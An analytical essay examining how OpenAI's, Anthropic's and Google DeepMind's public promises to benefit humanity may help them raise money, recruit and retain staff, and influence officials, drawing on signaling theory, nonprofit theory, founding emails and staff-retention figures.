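# How AI companies' promise to benefit humanity works in fundraising, hiring, lobbying and competition

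## What do AI companies promise humanity, and what are they accused of?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a statement that their purpose is to benefit humanity. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind is Google's artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory. All three are frontier companies, meaning they build some of the most capable AI models in existence. Their statements are examples of mission language, a company's public statements that its purpose is to benefit humanity as a whole.

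Businesses usually make smaller promises that customers can more or less check, such as an airline's promise of safe flights or a bank's promise to look after deposits. AI companies' promise to benefit humanity is much harder to check because it covers everyone and concerns a technology still being built. Critics argue that the promise is also very useful to the companies because it attracts money and staff, makes officials more sympathetic and gives the companies a reason to move quickly. Defenders reply that a company can sincerely make the promise and still benefit from making it.

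### What the companies promise

Google DeepMind has the shortest version of the promise: "Our mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity." The line appears in *Finding humour in AI*, a page on the company's website with a video about one of its staff.

OpenAI set out its mission in its 2018 Charter, a page of principles. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", "benefits all of humanity". In an unusual clause, OpenAI also commits to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years.

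Anthropic put its promise in its certificate of incorporation, the legal document that creates a company. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog post, compares the versions on file. The earliest, from 2021, committed the company to responsible development of advanced AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later version up to 2024 uses "for the long term benefit of humanity" instead. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before first selling shares to the public, keeps the later wording. Willison found the change dull compared with OpenAI's revisions. It is small, but it removed the only words that indicated what kind of improvement to look for. The new promise is vaguer but arguably also harder to keep, since an AI company could deliver "technological improvement" just by shipping a good product.

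Google DeepMind and Anthropic promise to build AI for a stated purpose, while OpenAI promises an outcome. Under its Charter, OpenAI also fulfills its mission if its work helps someone else achieve that outcome. In principle, OpenAI could therefore succeed without ever building AGI, whereas Google DeepMind and Anthropic have no obvious way to fulfill their missions without building AI.

None of the three mission sentences defines benefit, names who would measure it or describes what failure would look like.

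### The companies' legal forms

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, an organization that has no owners who can take its profits and must use its money for its stated purpose. People who manage something on behalf of others have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act in those others' interests. Directors of an ordinary company owe this duty, roughly speaking, to the shareholders, while directors of a charity owe it to the charitable purpose.

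Elon Musk's offer for Twitter in 2022 was far above what the directors' advisers thought the company was worth, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). Even if the directors had thought Musk the wrong person to run a public square, he said, turning down the offer would have breached their duty to shareholders.

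A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. If Twitter had been a PBC, its directors might have had to weigh more than the price when they sold it. Anthropic is a PBC, and OpenAI is now one too. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit company. The law does not specify how much weight the public benefit gets, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the form as giving the board "legal latitude". Directors may sacrifice some profit for the public benefit and must consider doing so.

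The two forms also differ in who can enforce their obligations. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal scholars, AI experts and former OpenAI employees, points out that state attorneys general can enforce a charity's duty to the public. In a PBC, the letter says, only shareholders can sue over how the company balances profit and public benefit, and shareholders mostly want more profit.

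OpenAI wrote in its Charter that "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and "fiduciary duty" has a legal meaning. OpenAI was a nonprofit at the time, and the sentence came close to describing its position. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restates the mission without that sentence.

### The accusation

The journalist Karen Hao makes the broadest case in *Empire of AI* (2025), a book about OpenAI. She compares the company to the colonial empires, which justified taking land and labor by claiming to bring progress to everyone. According to the book-summary site SoBrief, Hao argues that the mission is a formula for gathering power. It rallies talented people around a cause, lets the company cite frightening competitors to justify hoarding capital, and stays vague enough for the leadership to reinterpret as needed.

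Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, quotes the three missions together in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), a guest report for the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI and the public interest. Lévesque finds that the companies all "move to the beat of the market" whenever mission and money conflict.

Put together, the critics' complaints come to four claims, one for each audience that the language reaches.

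AI companies are accused of using mission language to attract investors and customers. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* makes this case using a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which warns of rogue AI, weapons of mass destruction and extreme concentration of wealth. The magazine calls the essay "a pitch deck too", referring to the slides a startup shows to investors. Calling a technology the most consequential in history is both a warning and a reason to invest, and "we are the responsible ones" sets a company apart from its rivals. Anthropic raised $30 billion seventeen days after the essay appeared.

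The essay probably did not cause the deal, since companies usually spend longer than seventeen days arranging one of that size. Mission language may also cost companies money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation could lead some investors to discount the stock. The clearest case of mission language bringing in funds may be the oldest. According to *Not for Private Gain*, OpenAI as a nonprofit raised $130.5 million from donors who believed in its mission.

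The claim about staff is that people will accept worse terms, or work with more devotion, for a cause than for an ordinary employer. Hao told Big Think that many Silicon Valley companies cultivate a sense of mission to get people to buy in, and that OpenAI took this much further than most.

The claim about officials is that lawmakers and regulators defer to a company that appears to be on the public's side. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Congress in 2023 that the principal beneficiary of its nonprofit was "humanity, not OpenAI investors". In September 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic said that America's most advanced models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing before release. Although the companies were asking for regulation, experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that they appeared to be seeking public favor and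 the chance to set the terms of their own safety rules (Burke, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*). Testing the claim therefore requires looking at who writes the rules, rather than counting how many rules a company supports.

The promise to benefit humanity can also justify racing to build AGI, if a company will share the benefits with everyone and its rivals will not. OpenAI's Charter makes a mild form of this argument, saying that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective because advocacy alone would not be enough. I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review of 'Empire of AI'* describes Hao's harsher version as a story of a good empire against an evil one, often China, that rallies talent and capital and draws attention away from more immediate harms. In the Charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing and assist another project under certain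 conditions.

### Effect, intent and conduct

Each of the four claims combines three assertions, about effect, intent and conduct, and any one can be true without the others. The first is that mission language gives the company an advantage, which can be called positioning whether or not anyone intends it. The second is that the company uses the language to get that advantage. The third is that the language does not constrain the company's decisions.

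Suppose an engineer turns down a better-paid job to join an AI company because it has promised to stop racing if a safer rival pulls ahead. The founders made the promise because they feared a race, without thinking about recruitment. Five years later a safer rival does pull ahead, and the company stops racing. The assertion about effect is true, because the promise helped the company hire the engineer, but the assertions about intent and conduct are false.

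The published accusations are less about lying than about the companies' conduct and its effects. The New Republic criticizes both but largely drops the charge of bad intent. It declines to call the companies hypocrites, grants that technologists' optimism is sincere, and blames a situation in which any company that stopped would lose its staff and its valuation while China carried on. Lévesque's finding is also about conduct. Hao comes closest to alleging bad intent, describing a leadership that bends a vague mission to its needs. But Hao, quoted by PPC Land, also calls the belief that AGI will benefit humanity a "quasi religious ideology" and one of OpenAI's driving motivators, which implies that the people it motivates believe it.

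The main reply comes from Anthropic's founders. They hold that safety and social benefit "go hand in hand with profits and commercial success", according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). In their view, a company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales, so commercial success is part of the plan and not evidence of bad faith.

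This defense works fairly well against the charge about intent but does little against the charge about conduct. The mission constrains a company only when safety and profit conflict, so the charge about conduct depends on how the company acts in those cases.

### What evidence could bear on each part

| Audience | Effect | Intent | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors and customers | Terms that investors and buyers accept from these companies, against similar companies without a mission | Investor presentations and emails that treat the mission as a selling point | Revenue refused; limits on investors' returns kept or dropped |
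| Staff | Pay, job offers accepted and departures, against rivals | Internal recruiting plans | Resources that promised safety work actually gets |
| Officials | Lighter rules, or rules close to the company's own draft | Lobbying records set beside public statements | Support for rules that would cost the company something |
| Anyone asked to back a race | Funders and officials who repeat the argument when they back faster development | Private discussion of rivals | Delays or halts when the company's own conditions for them arise |

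Outcomes such as funding and hiring are the easiest part to observe, but perhaps the hardest to attribute to a company's mission language. The companies with the grandest missions also build some of the best models, which gives investors and engineers good reason to choose them anyway. A fair test would compare companies that differ only in their mission language, but there are very few frontier companies to compare.

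The best evidence of intent is what people wrote when they didn't expect the public to read it, though even this can be ambiguous. *Not for Private Gain* quotes a 2015 message in which Altman reasons that humanity will develop AI anyway and that someone other than Google should do it first. He suggests a nonprofit so that the technology "belongs to the world", with startup-like pay for the people working on it, and expects to sign up many of the top 50 or so. The message probably reflects public spirit, rivalry and a recruiting plan all at once.

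A change of tone between audiences is weaker evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that Anthropic wants to claim a "Big Mission" while sounding as much as possible like a normal company, and that it plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. The tone could be deliberate, or it could just result from securities lawyers drafting the document.

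A company's conduct should be the best evidence of its commitment to its mission, but a safe decision that is also profitable doesn't show that commitment. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Kreps also thinks that many people in Silicon Valley truly believe they are working for the good of humanity, but that someone immersed in that environment might not ask the right questions about how to measure it. A sincere company could therefore still fail to benefit humanity.

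Anthropic and OpenAI have made their models much more careful about dangerous questions, while Chinese models that anyone can download will likely answer whatever a user asks. The test Kreps had in mind is whether the two companies will keep their restrictions if customers start leaving for those models.

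## How can a promise that anyone can make be worth anything?

Publishing a promise to benefit humanity costs almost nothing, so a company that cares only about profit can do it as easily as a sincere one, and the promise can't be used to tell them apart. Economists call this kind of statement cheap talk. Turning customers away is expensive, so Anthropic and OpenAI would give some evidence of sincerity if they kept doing it.

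Investors, engineers and officials can see that any company could make this promise, yet critics say that mission language wins them over. Economists, lawyers and sociologists have suggested several ways this could happen, some of which don't require the company to mean what it says.

### Costly signals

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagined an employer who can't tell able applicants from less able ones before hiring them. An able worker is worth 2 to the employer and a less able worker is worth 1. Both can get an education, but in this example it doesn't make either of them better at the job. Each unit of education costs the less able worker 1, in money and effort, and the able worker half as much.

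Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less able worker who got the education would have only 0.5 left after paying for it, so it is better to skip it and take the wage of 1. An able worker would have 1.25 left, so it is better to get the education. The employer then finds that the educated workers are the able ones and has no reason to change the pay rule. Any threshold between 1 and 2 works the same way.

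The result depends on education costing some workers more than others. If it cost everyone the same, both kinds of worker would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it. A costly signal is therefore an act that an insincere company would find too expensive to copy. A huge advertising campaign about humanity is expensive but doesn't qualify, because an opportunist can buy one at the same price as anyone else.

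As an invented example, suppose an AI company can make a binding commitment to give up certain profitable business. Investors and engineers who trust the commitment will supply money and work on terms worth 100 to the company. The commitment costs a sincere company 40, because it would have refused most of that business anyway, and costs an opportunist 140, because it wanted all of the business.

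| Net gain from committing | Sincere company | Opportunist |
|---|---|---|
| The commitment is binding | 100 − 40 = 60 | 100 − 140 = −40 |
| The company can leave it later for 10 | 100 − 40 = 60 | 100 − 10 = 90 |

Only the sincere company makes the binding commitment, so investors and engineers are right to trust a company that has made it. But if getting out is cheap, the opportunist also makes the commitment, collects the 100, pays 10 to leave and ends up better off than the sincere company.

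Investors and engineers would eventually notice if half of the companies making the commitment were opportunists, and they might then offer terms worth only 50. The sincere company would gain 10 and the opportunist 40. If only 30% were sincere and the terms were worth 30, the sincere company would lose 10 by committing and would stop. Only opportunists would then make the commitment, so it would be worth nothing to anyone.

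An opportunist must therefore stand to lose at least as much by leaving the commitment as they would gain. A loss that is large enough at first can become too small as a company grows. For example, a loss of 120 deters an opportunist while trust is worth 100, but not once trust is worth 500. AI companies have kept some of their real commitments and undone others, and in each case one of the first things to check is how much the company stood to lose by leaving.

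Spence's job applicants enter the market only a few times, so they have no reputation to protect. Spence noted that more prominent players can rely on a reputation for reliable signals instead. AI companies can do this because they keep going back to the same investors, engineers and officials. Breaking a promise that anyone could have made can then damage a company's reputation, but only if people can see that the company has broken it. That is very hard to see when a company promises to benefit humanity without defining the benefit. OpenAI's promise in its Charter to stop competing with a safer rival is easier to check, because outsiders could see whether OpenAI had stopped.

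Spence also pointed out that students needn't think of themselves as signaling. They may get an education simply because it pays. Likewise, founders who bind their company out of conviction needn't think of it as a signal.

### Organizations that may not pay out their profits

A company can also earn trust by giving up the reward for cheating. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann made this argument about nonprofits in 1980, and *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) retells it. Nobody who controls a nonprofit may take its profits, and this rule matters most where buyers can't judge what they are getting, a problem Hansmann called contract failure. A patient in an emergency, for example, can't compare hospitals or tell whether the doctors are cutting corners, so the patient has some reason to prefer a hospital where nobody can pocket the savings from worse care.

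In the terms of the invented example, becoming a nonprofit is a commitment that costs an opportunist more than a sincere company, because the opportunist wanted the profits. Someone who pays for AI that benefits humanity also seems worse off than the patient, who will at least find out whether the treatment worked.

Ellman (1982), in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, objected that Hansmann's theory of contract failure explains donors but not customers. A donor pays for something that other people receive, and usually can't check that they received it. A ChatGPT customer can see whether the answers are any good. The theory therefore fits OpenAI's early donors much better than its current subscribers.

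Other scholars doubt that nonprofits deserve the trust. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than for-profit companies, and that comparing what their managers personally gain from cheating is the wrong way to judge this. Hwang and Lund also point out that nonprofits have no shareholders, who watch an ordinary company's managers because their own money is at stake, and that the state attorneys general who are supposed to watch nonprofits generally lack the resources. Nonprofit managers can't take profits, but they could still pay themselves high salaries.

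Hwang and Lund think Hansmann's theory is incomplete for a different reason. Foundations control the brewer Carlsberg and the furniture company IKEA, even though customers can judge beer and furniture without a charity's reassurance. They argue that a purpose can serve some of the functions that shareholders serve in other companies. It gives managers a direction, motivates staff, and gives outsiders a standard to hold managers to. But the purpose has to be authentic, which they think depends on sacrificing profits. They therefore oppose laws that would make every company adopt a purpose, since having one would no longer be evidence that a company meant it. They admit that their evidence that businesses with a purpose do better is largely anecdotal.

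They count both OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. Anthropic fits poorly, because it is a public benefit corporation and may pay profits to its shareholders. Its legal form therefore doesn't provide Hansmann's reason for trust, that nobody there can get rich by cutting corners. Its investors have given up some control, since the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board.

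### Workers who share the purpose

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models what happens when workers care about the result of their work as well as their pay. In the model, an employer hires a worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. Effort makes success more likely, but each increase in effort is more tiring than the last. The employer can't see how hard the worker tries, so it offers a bonus for success. Some workers also get satisfaction from success because they share the project's mission. A worker's effort equals the bonus plus this satisfaction, so an employer can get the same effort with a smaller bonus from a worker who shares the mission.

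To illustrate the model, suppose success is worth 60 to the employer and each unit of reward, in money or satisfaction, raises the chance of success by one percentage point.

- The employer's best bonus for a worker who cares only about money is 30. The project succeeds 30% of the time, and the employer keeps 30 from each success, or 9 on average.
- For a worker who gets satisfaction worth 20 from success, the best bonus is 20. The project succeeds 40% of the time, and the employer keeps 40 from each success, or 16 on average.

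The employer pays the believer less and gets more effort. If a rival with no mission offers both workers a bonus of 50, the employer has to match it for the worker who cares only about money but can keep the believer for 30. Competition raises both workers' pay, but the believer still costs 20 less. Critics make roughly this claim when they say that AI companies use their missions to hire on better terms. Experiments on pay and purpose test whether real workers behave this way.

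In the model, an employer can also use its mission in place of some pay. If a company wants faster products and a researcher wants safer ones, a mission between the two will make the researcher work harder for a smaller bonus. But this works only if the company can commit to that mission.

Besley and Ghatak assume that workers can see an employer's real mission, whereas an applicant to an AI company sees mostly what the company has published. They write that when workers fear "mission drift", in which the employer changes direction after hiring them, good candidates become harder to recruit and existing staff lose motivation. Nonprofit status, a board of trustees and a leader who personally believes in the mission can all reassure workers. If the employer could write the mission into an enforceable contract, nonprofit status would make no difference.

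So the theory of motivated workers doesn't show that cheap talk is believable, but it does show that a company has good reason to back up its talk with something costlier. It also explains how a company could get stuck with a promise it never meant. Workers who joined for the mission resist changes to it, and Besley and Ghatak expect them to work less hard when an outside funder forces a change. For an opportunist who has hired believers, abandoning the promise may therefore cost much more than 10. If enough of them would leave, it could cost more than the 100 that made the promise attractive. This depends on the staff noticing the change and being willing to give up their jobs over it.

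### Promises that help to fulfill themselves

A promise about a technology can also help bring the technology about. Sociologists study this in a field called the sociology of expectations, and some of them set up the Expectations Network in 2002 to work on it. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) describe their approach as looking at the future instead of into it. They study how people use a forecast now, for example to raise money or coordinate research, and not whether it will come true.

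Researchers or a company announce what a technology will do, which attracts investors and staff long before there is a product to sell. Their money and work produce some progress, the progress makes the announcement more credible, and more money and people follow. This can happen even if nobody is lying and the forecast was unlikely when it was first made. Investors don't have to believe that the company is sincere, as long as other people seem likely to fund it too. Brown and Michael mention Al Gore's description of the internet as an "information superhighway", which helped build momentum by making one particular future sound necessary.

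Many of these promises fail. Brown and Michael studied xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissue in human surgery, through interviews with people in research, policy and surgery and focus groups with the public. Supporters had hoped for a convenient supply of organs, but there were disputes about whether patients' bodies would reject the tissue and whether diseases would pass from animals to people. Failed promises have sometimes badly damaged the reputation of whole professions and industries, and people remember them when the next promise comes along. An extravagant promise may therefore harm its makers later, even if it has no drawbacks for them at first.

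Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that AI companies have found a way to avoid the disappointment that ends ordinary hype when a product arrives late or doesn't work. "Deep hype" promises a transformation of civilization at some unspecified date, so it never clearly fails and can go on attracting investment and political attention. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how much investment the promises attracted.

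AI companies are making two promises. The first is that they will build extremely capable AI, which has become much easier to check now that people can use the systems. The second is that everyone will benefit, which is about as hard to check as ever. Making the first promise can help companies keep it, because it can attract money and engineers, which make capable AI more likely. Money and engineers don't by themselves make it more likely that the benefits will reach everyone. Keeping the first promise may still make people readier to believe the second, even though it is weak evidence for it.

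### Two chief executives' essays

In the autumn of 2024, Altman and Amodei each published an essay about the future of AI on a personal website. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* is about a thousand words long, and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is about ten thousand. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares them using critical discourse analysis, which examines how a text's wording and omissions make one view of the world seem natural. It analyzes each essay separately, then identifies four rhetorical moves that they share despite their differences in length and style.

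In the self-exemption move, the writer rejects the role of prophet and then takes it on. Amodei writes that he is put off by AI leaders who sound like prophets leading their people to salvation. He then forecasts a doubling of the human lifespan and cures for most mental illness. Barkett's example from Altman is less convincing, because it is a single remark that the story won't be entirely positive, which looks like ordinary hedging.

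Teleological naturalization means presenting AGI as the next stage of history rather than as the result of particular people's decisions. Altman, for example, traces history from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to the Intelligence Age, and reduces decades of research and investment to three words, "deep learning worked".

A writer makes a qualified acknowledgment by admitting a risk and then fitting it into the optimistic story. Altman, for example, raises job losses and answers that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.

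Implicit indispensability means presenting a company as necessary to the future without mentioning its business. Amodei names Anthropic only twice, and neither essay mentions competitors, revenue or investors. But the future the essays describe depends on some company building very powerful AI.

Barkett concludes that the essays' common moves come more from the position OpenAI and Anthropic share than from either leader's choice, and doesn't treat them as evidence of bad faith. The companies compete, their leaders have very different public images, and each has good reason to sound unlike the other, yet the essays work in the same way. Both companies are building a technology that could change society, with enormous commercial stakes, little established regulation and a public suspicious of their motives. Barkett allows that imitation and shared market pressures may explain part of the similarity.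 If the conclusion is right, a new chief executive would probably write much the same essay. Asking for more humility wouldn't help either, because Amodei's essay already begins with it.

This is a lot to conclude from two texts. Barkett limits the claim on the grounds that no other company is in quite the same position. But the claim needs a comparison with a company in a different position whose chief executive writes differently. Without one, the four moves could be ones that any chief executive makes when writing about the future of their own industry.

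The kind of text also seems to matter. Anthropic was still a leading AI company with a lot of money at stake when it filed its S-1, yet the filing has the businesslike tone that Mowshowitz noticed. Barkett recommends putting AI companies in more situations where they have to present their interests as commercial.

The study also has no evidence about how readers responded. Amodei explains at the start of his essay that he has avoided writing about AI's benefits partly because AI companies that do so can sound like propagandists. By Spence's reasoning, this explanation should not reassure readers, since an opportunist could have written it just as easily, but it may have reassured many of them anyway. Finding out would take surveys or experiments with the investors, engineers and officials who read such essays, which Barkett leaves to later research.

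## Does the mission help companies hire and keep people?

OpenAI's founders discussed using their mission to recruit people while they were still writing it. Their emails from 2015 and 2016 became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and through OpenAI's own blog posts, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* puts them in order. Both sides had reasons to pick the emails that helped them, so the collection may leave out a lot, but it is still some of the best evidence of what the founders wanted the mission to do.

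### The founding emails

In November 2015 Greg Brockman sent Elon Musk, his fellow founder and OpenAI's most prominent backer, a draft of the blog post that would announce OpenAI. Brockman thought the message mostly needed to appeal to researchers, "or at least the subset we want to hire". He hoped to get people talking about humanity winning instead of one company winning, and he called this the best way for OpenAI to become a leading research institution. Musk suggested a short version to get the public rooting for OpenAI and a longer one for recruits.

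On December 8 Musk sent Altman new opening paragraphs. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent", he wrote, adding that he wasn't sure Brockman understood this. In his draft, he gave OpenAI the goal of advancing AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". He also acknowledged that the pay was low and hoped that the goal and the structure would matter most "to the best in the field". Altman rewrote the middle but kept the passages about the goal and the pay.

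So at least one founder wanted OpenAI's first mission statement mainly for recruiting. The statement could still have been sincere. If Musk believed that a rival would otherwise build dangerous AI, hiring the best researchers was how he could prevent it. In February 2016 he told Brockman, a colleague he had no obvious reason to mislead about this, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

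Altman used pay as well as the mission to keep OpenAI's first recruits. On December 11, the day of the launch, he heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone joining OpenAI, and asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. He thought the recruits were "all motivated by the mission", but he wanted to show them that OpenAI would look after them. An hour later he reported that they felt great and were saying that DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. OpenAI still raised their pay. According to Brockman, the day after the launch it added $100,000 to the founding team's offers of $175,000 each and asked them to promise to ignore all counteroffers.

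This is roughly what happens in Besley and Ghatak's model, where a rival's offer pushes up even a believer's pay.

A list of salaries that Brockman sent to Musk in February 2016 gives some idea of how much pay people gave up to join OpenAI. Founding staff received a package worth about $535,000 a year, including stock in startups backed by Y Combinator, the investment firm that Altman ran. The stock was worth roughly $260,000 a year at the rate Brockman used to convert bonuses into stock. Wojciech Zaremba had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory, so he gave up perhaps $700,000 a year. John Schulman had an offer of $250,000 from DeepMind and thought he could easily get $300,000, so joining OpenAI probably cost him nothing.

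After the launch, OpenAI lowered its standard offer to a salary of $175,000 and a performance bonus of $125,000. Andrew Tulloch, who was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, was close to accepting but worried about the pay cut. Ian Goodfellow, who was earning $765,000 in cash and stock at Google, said that money wasn't his main concern, but he wanted to be able to buy a house in the Bay Area. Brockman asked Musk whether OpenAI should hold firm. Musk told him to offer more, because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind".

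The mission may have saved OpenAI hundreds of thousands of dollars a year on some researchers. The mission's share of the saving is hard to determine because OpenAI also offered a small group of unusually good colleagues and some famous backers. In June 2015, Altman told Musk that even just having Musk's public support would help with recruiting.

The emails about openness are more awkward for OpenAI. On January 2, 2016, Musk received an email warning that OpenAI's plan to publish its AI for anyone to use could be very dangerous. The copy of the court exhibit in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) identifies the sender as Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the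 name meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. But he said sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup".

In March 2016 a fact checker from Wired asked Brockman whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. He replied that this was the best approach in the short term, because OpenAI always did whatever would most benefit the world, and that it might later hold back dangerous technology. He didn't mention recruitment. OpenAI (2024) quoted Sutskever's email in a blog post to show that Musk had known the mission didn't require openness. The main text ends the quotation just before the words about recruitment, but OpenAI published the email itself with the post.

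A researcher who joined in 2016 because OpenAI shared its work could have learned from Brockman that the sharing might end, but could not have known that Sutskever valued it partly as a way to hire people. Sutskever's view is stronger evidence of intent than Musk's remark about the launch, because it concerns a policy that the founders already expected to drop. Besley and Ghatak would call the later change mission drift.

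### Who stays and who leaves

The three companies now employ thousands of people, and outsiders can track some of their employees' job changes. SignalFire (2025), a report by a venture capital firm, uses LinkedIn profiles to measure how many employees were still at a company two years after joining. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports later hiring and departure figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that uses public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies.

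| Company | Staff still there after two years (SignalFire) | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 | not given |

DeepMind's arrivals figure is for the third quarter of 2026, and the others are for 2025. SignalFire's figure for Meta covers the whole company because LinkedIn doesn't list Meta's AI staff separately.

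SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. People who think Anthropic's mission gives it an edge often cite these figures, but several other factors could explain them.

Company size is one reason the ratio of moves between two companies can mislead. If 80 people leave a company of 4,000 for a company of 1,000, and 10 move the other way, the ratio is 8 to 1. But the larger company has lost 2% of its staff and the smaller one 1%, so people at the larger company are only twice as likely to switch. SignalFire's note on its methods mentions no adjustment for size, though SignalFire acknowledges in its report that some of the movement is expected because DeepMind has a larger and longer-serving staff.

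Growth has a similar effect on Zeki's figures. Suppose two companies each lose 10 of every 100 employees in a year. If one grows by 152%, as Anthropic's research and engineering staff has, it must hire 162 people, or about 16 for each departure. If the other grows by 27%, like DeepMind, it must hire 37, or fewer than 4 for each departure. The first ratio is more than four times the second, even though employees are equally likely to leave either company. The actual gap between Anthropic and DeepMind is about elevenfold, so growth probably doesn't explain all of it. Anthropic also couldn't have grown so fast if people hadn't wanted to work there, but they may have been drawn by the money, the products or the mission.

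SignalFire doesn't mention the mission in its explanation. It credits Anthropic with giving researchers autonomy, flexible work and a career path that doesn't force them into management, and adds that engineers like to work for a company whose products they use. Anthropic's 80% retention rate is also based on people who joined when the company was young. That group was probably fairly small, so a few more departures could have put Anthropic behind DeepMind.

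Retention doesn't follow the missions very well either. OpenAI has made the most elaborate promises to humanity, but it kept its staff only slightly better than Meta did. DeepMind did almost as well as Anthropic, but it was reportedly using contracts that stopped some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months (Nolan 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). OpenAI reportedly offered some researchers bonuses of more than $2 million to stay. When most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave after the board fired Altman in November 2023, they were defending both a leader they liked and the value of their shares, so it is hard to separate loyalty from money there too.

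The mission does seem to have influenced where some people work. Jan Leike, a prominent safety researcher, left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 and complained that OpenAI was putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. Both companies promised to benefit humanity, and Leike chose between them based on what they did.

DeepMind's promise to build AI responsibly for humanity's benefit is very close to Anthropic's, but that didn't stop people from leaving. In the second quarter of 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left, and by the third quarter of 2026 it hired about 2. Of those who left in the most recent year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. It would be odd for so many to choose Meta over OpenAI if they were looking for the most inspiring promise to humanity, and Meta was recruiting with very large pay packages.

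Current and former DeepMind staff told Fortune that people left because of cash from Meta and Microsoft, the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public, low morale, and frustration about Google's place in the AI race. Zeki's researchers also cited limits on publishing. DeepMind had introduced a tougher review of research papers and a six-month delay for some that might help competitors. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

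This also looks like mission drift, although DeepMind's stated mission hadn't changed. These researchers had signed up to do open-ended science that they could publish. A company can lose people who came for something more specific than its promise to benefit humanity, even if that stated promise stays the same.

### Pay and the mission at Anthropic

In the summer of 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, offered some researchers at rival companies packages of around $100 million. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Meta was "trying to buy something that cannot be bought", meaning commitment to the mission. *AMD CEO won't offer $100 million salaries to poach talent* (Burleigh, 2025) reports Amodei's claim that most Anthropic employees turned Meta down and that some "wouldn't even talk" to Zuckerberg. Amodei refused to match the offers. Anthropic assigns each candidate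 to a level with set pay and doesn't negotiate, and he thought exceptions would be unfair and would destroy the company's culture.

Turning down $100 million for a cause is about as strong a sign of commitment as an employee can give, but Amodei didn't say how many people received or refused offers, and he had good reason to describe his staff as loyal. Employees who refused also kept their stake in Anthropic. By August 2026 the company was aiming to go public at a value of about $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). Staying may have been the better financial choice for some early employees, and those who expected this could have refused the offers without believing in the mission.

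The same article puts base salaries for senior software engineers at Anthropic between $320,000 and $405,000, before any shares. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries* says the company reportedly pays more than any other AI company. So Anthropic doesn't seem to be getting the discount that OpenAI got on some of its founding staff. Because its pay levels are fixed, Anthropic also can't pay someone who believes in the mission less than a colleague at the same level, as the employer in Besley and Ghatak's model would. Any advantage from the mission would have to come from who applies, how hard they work and how long they stay.

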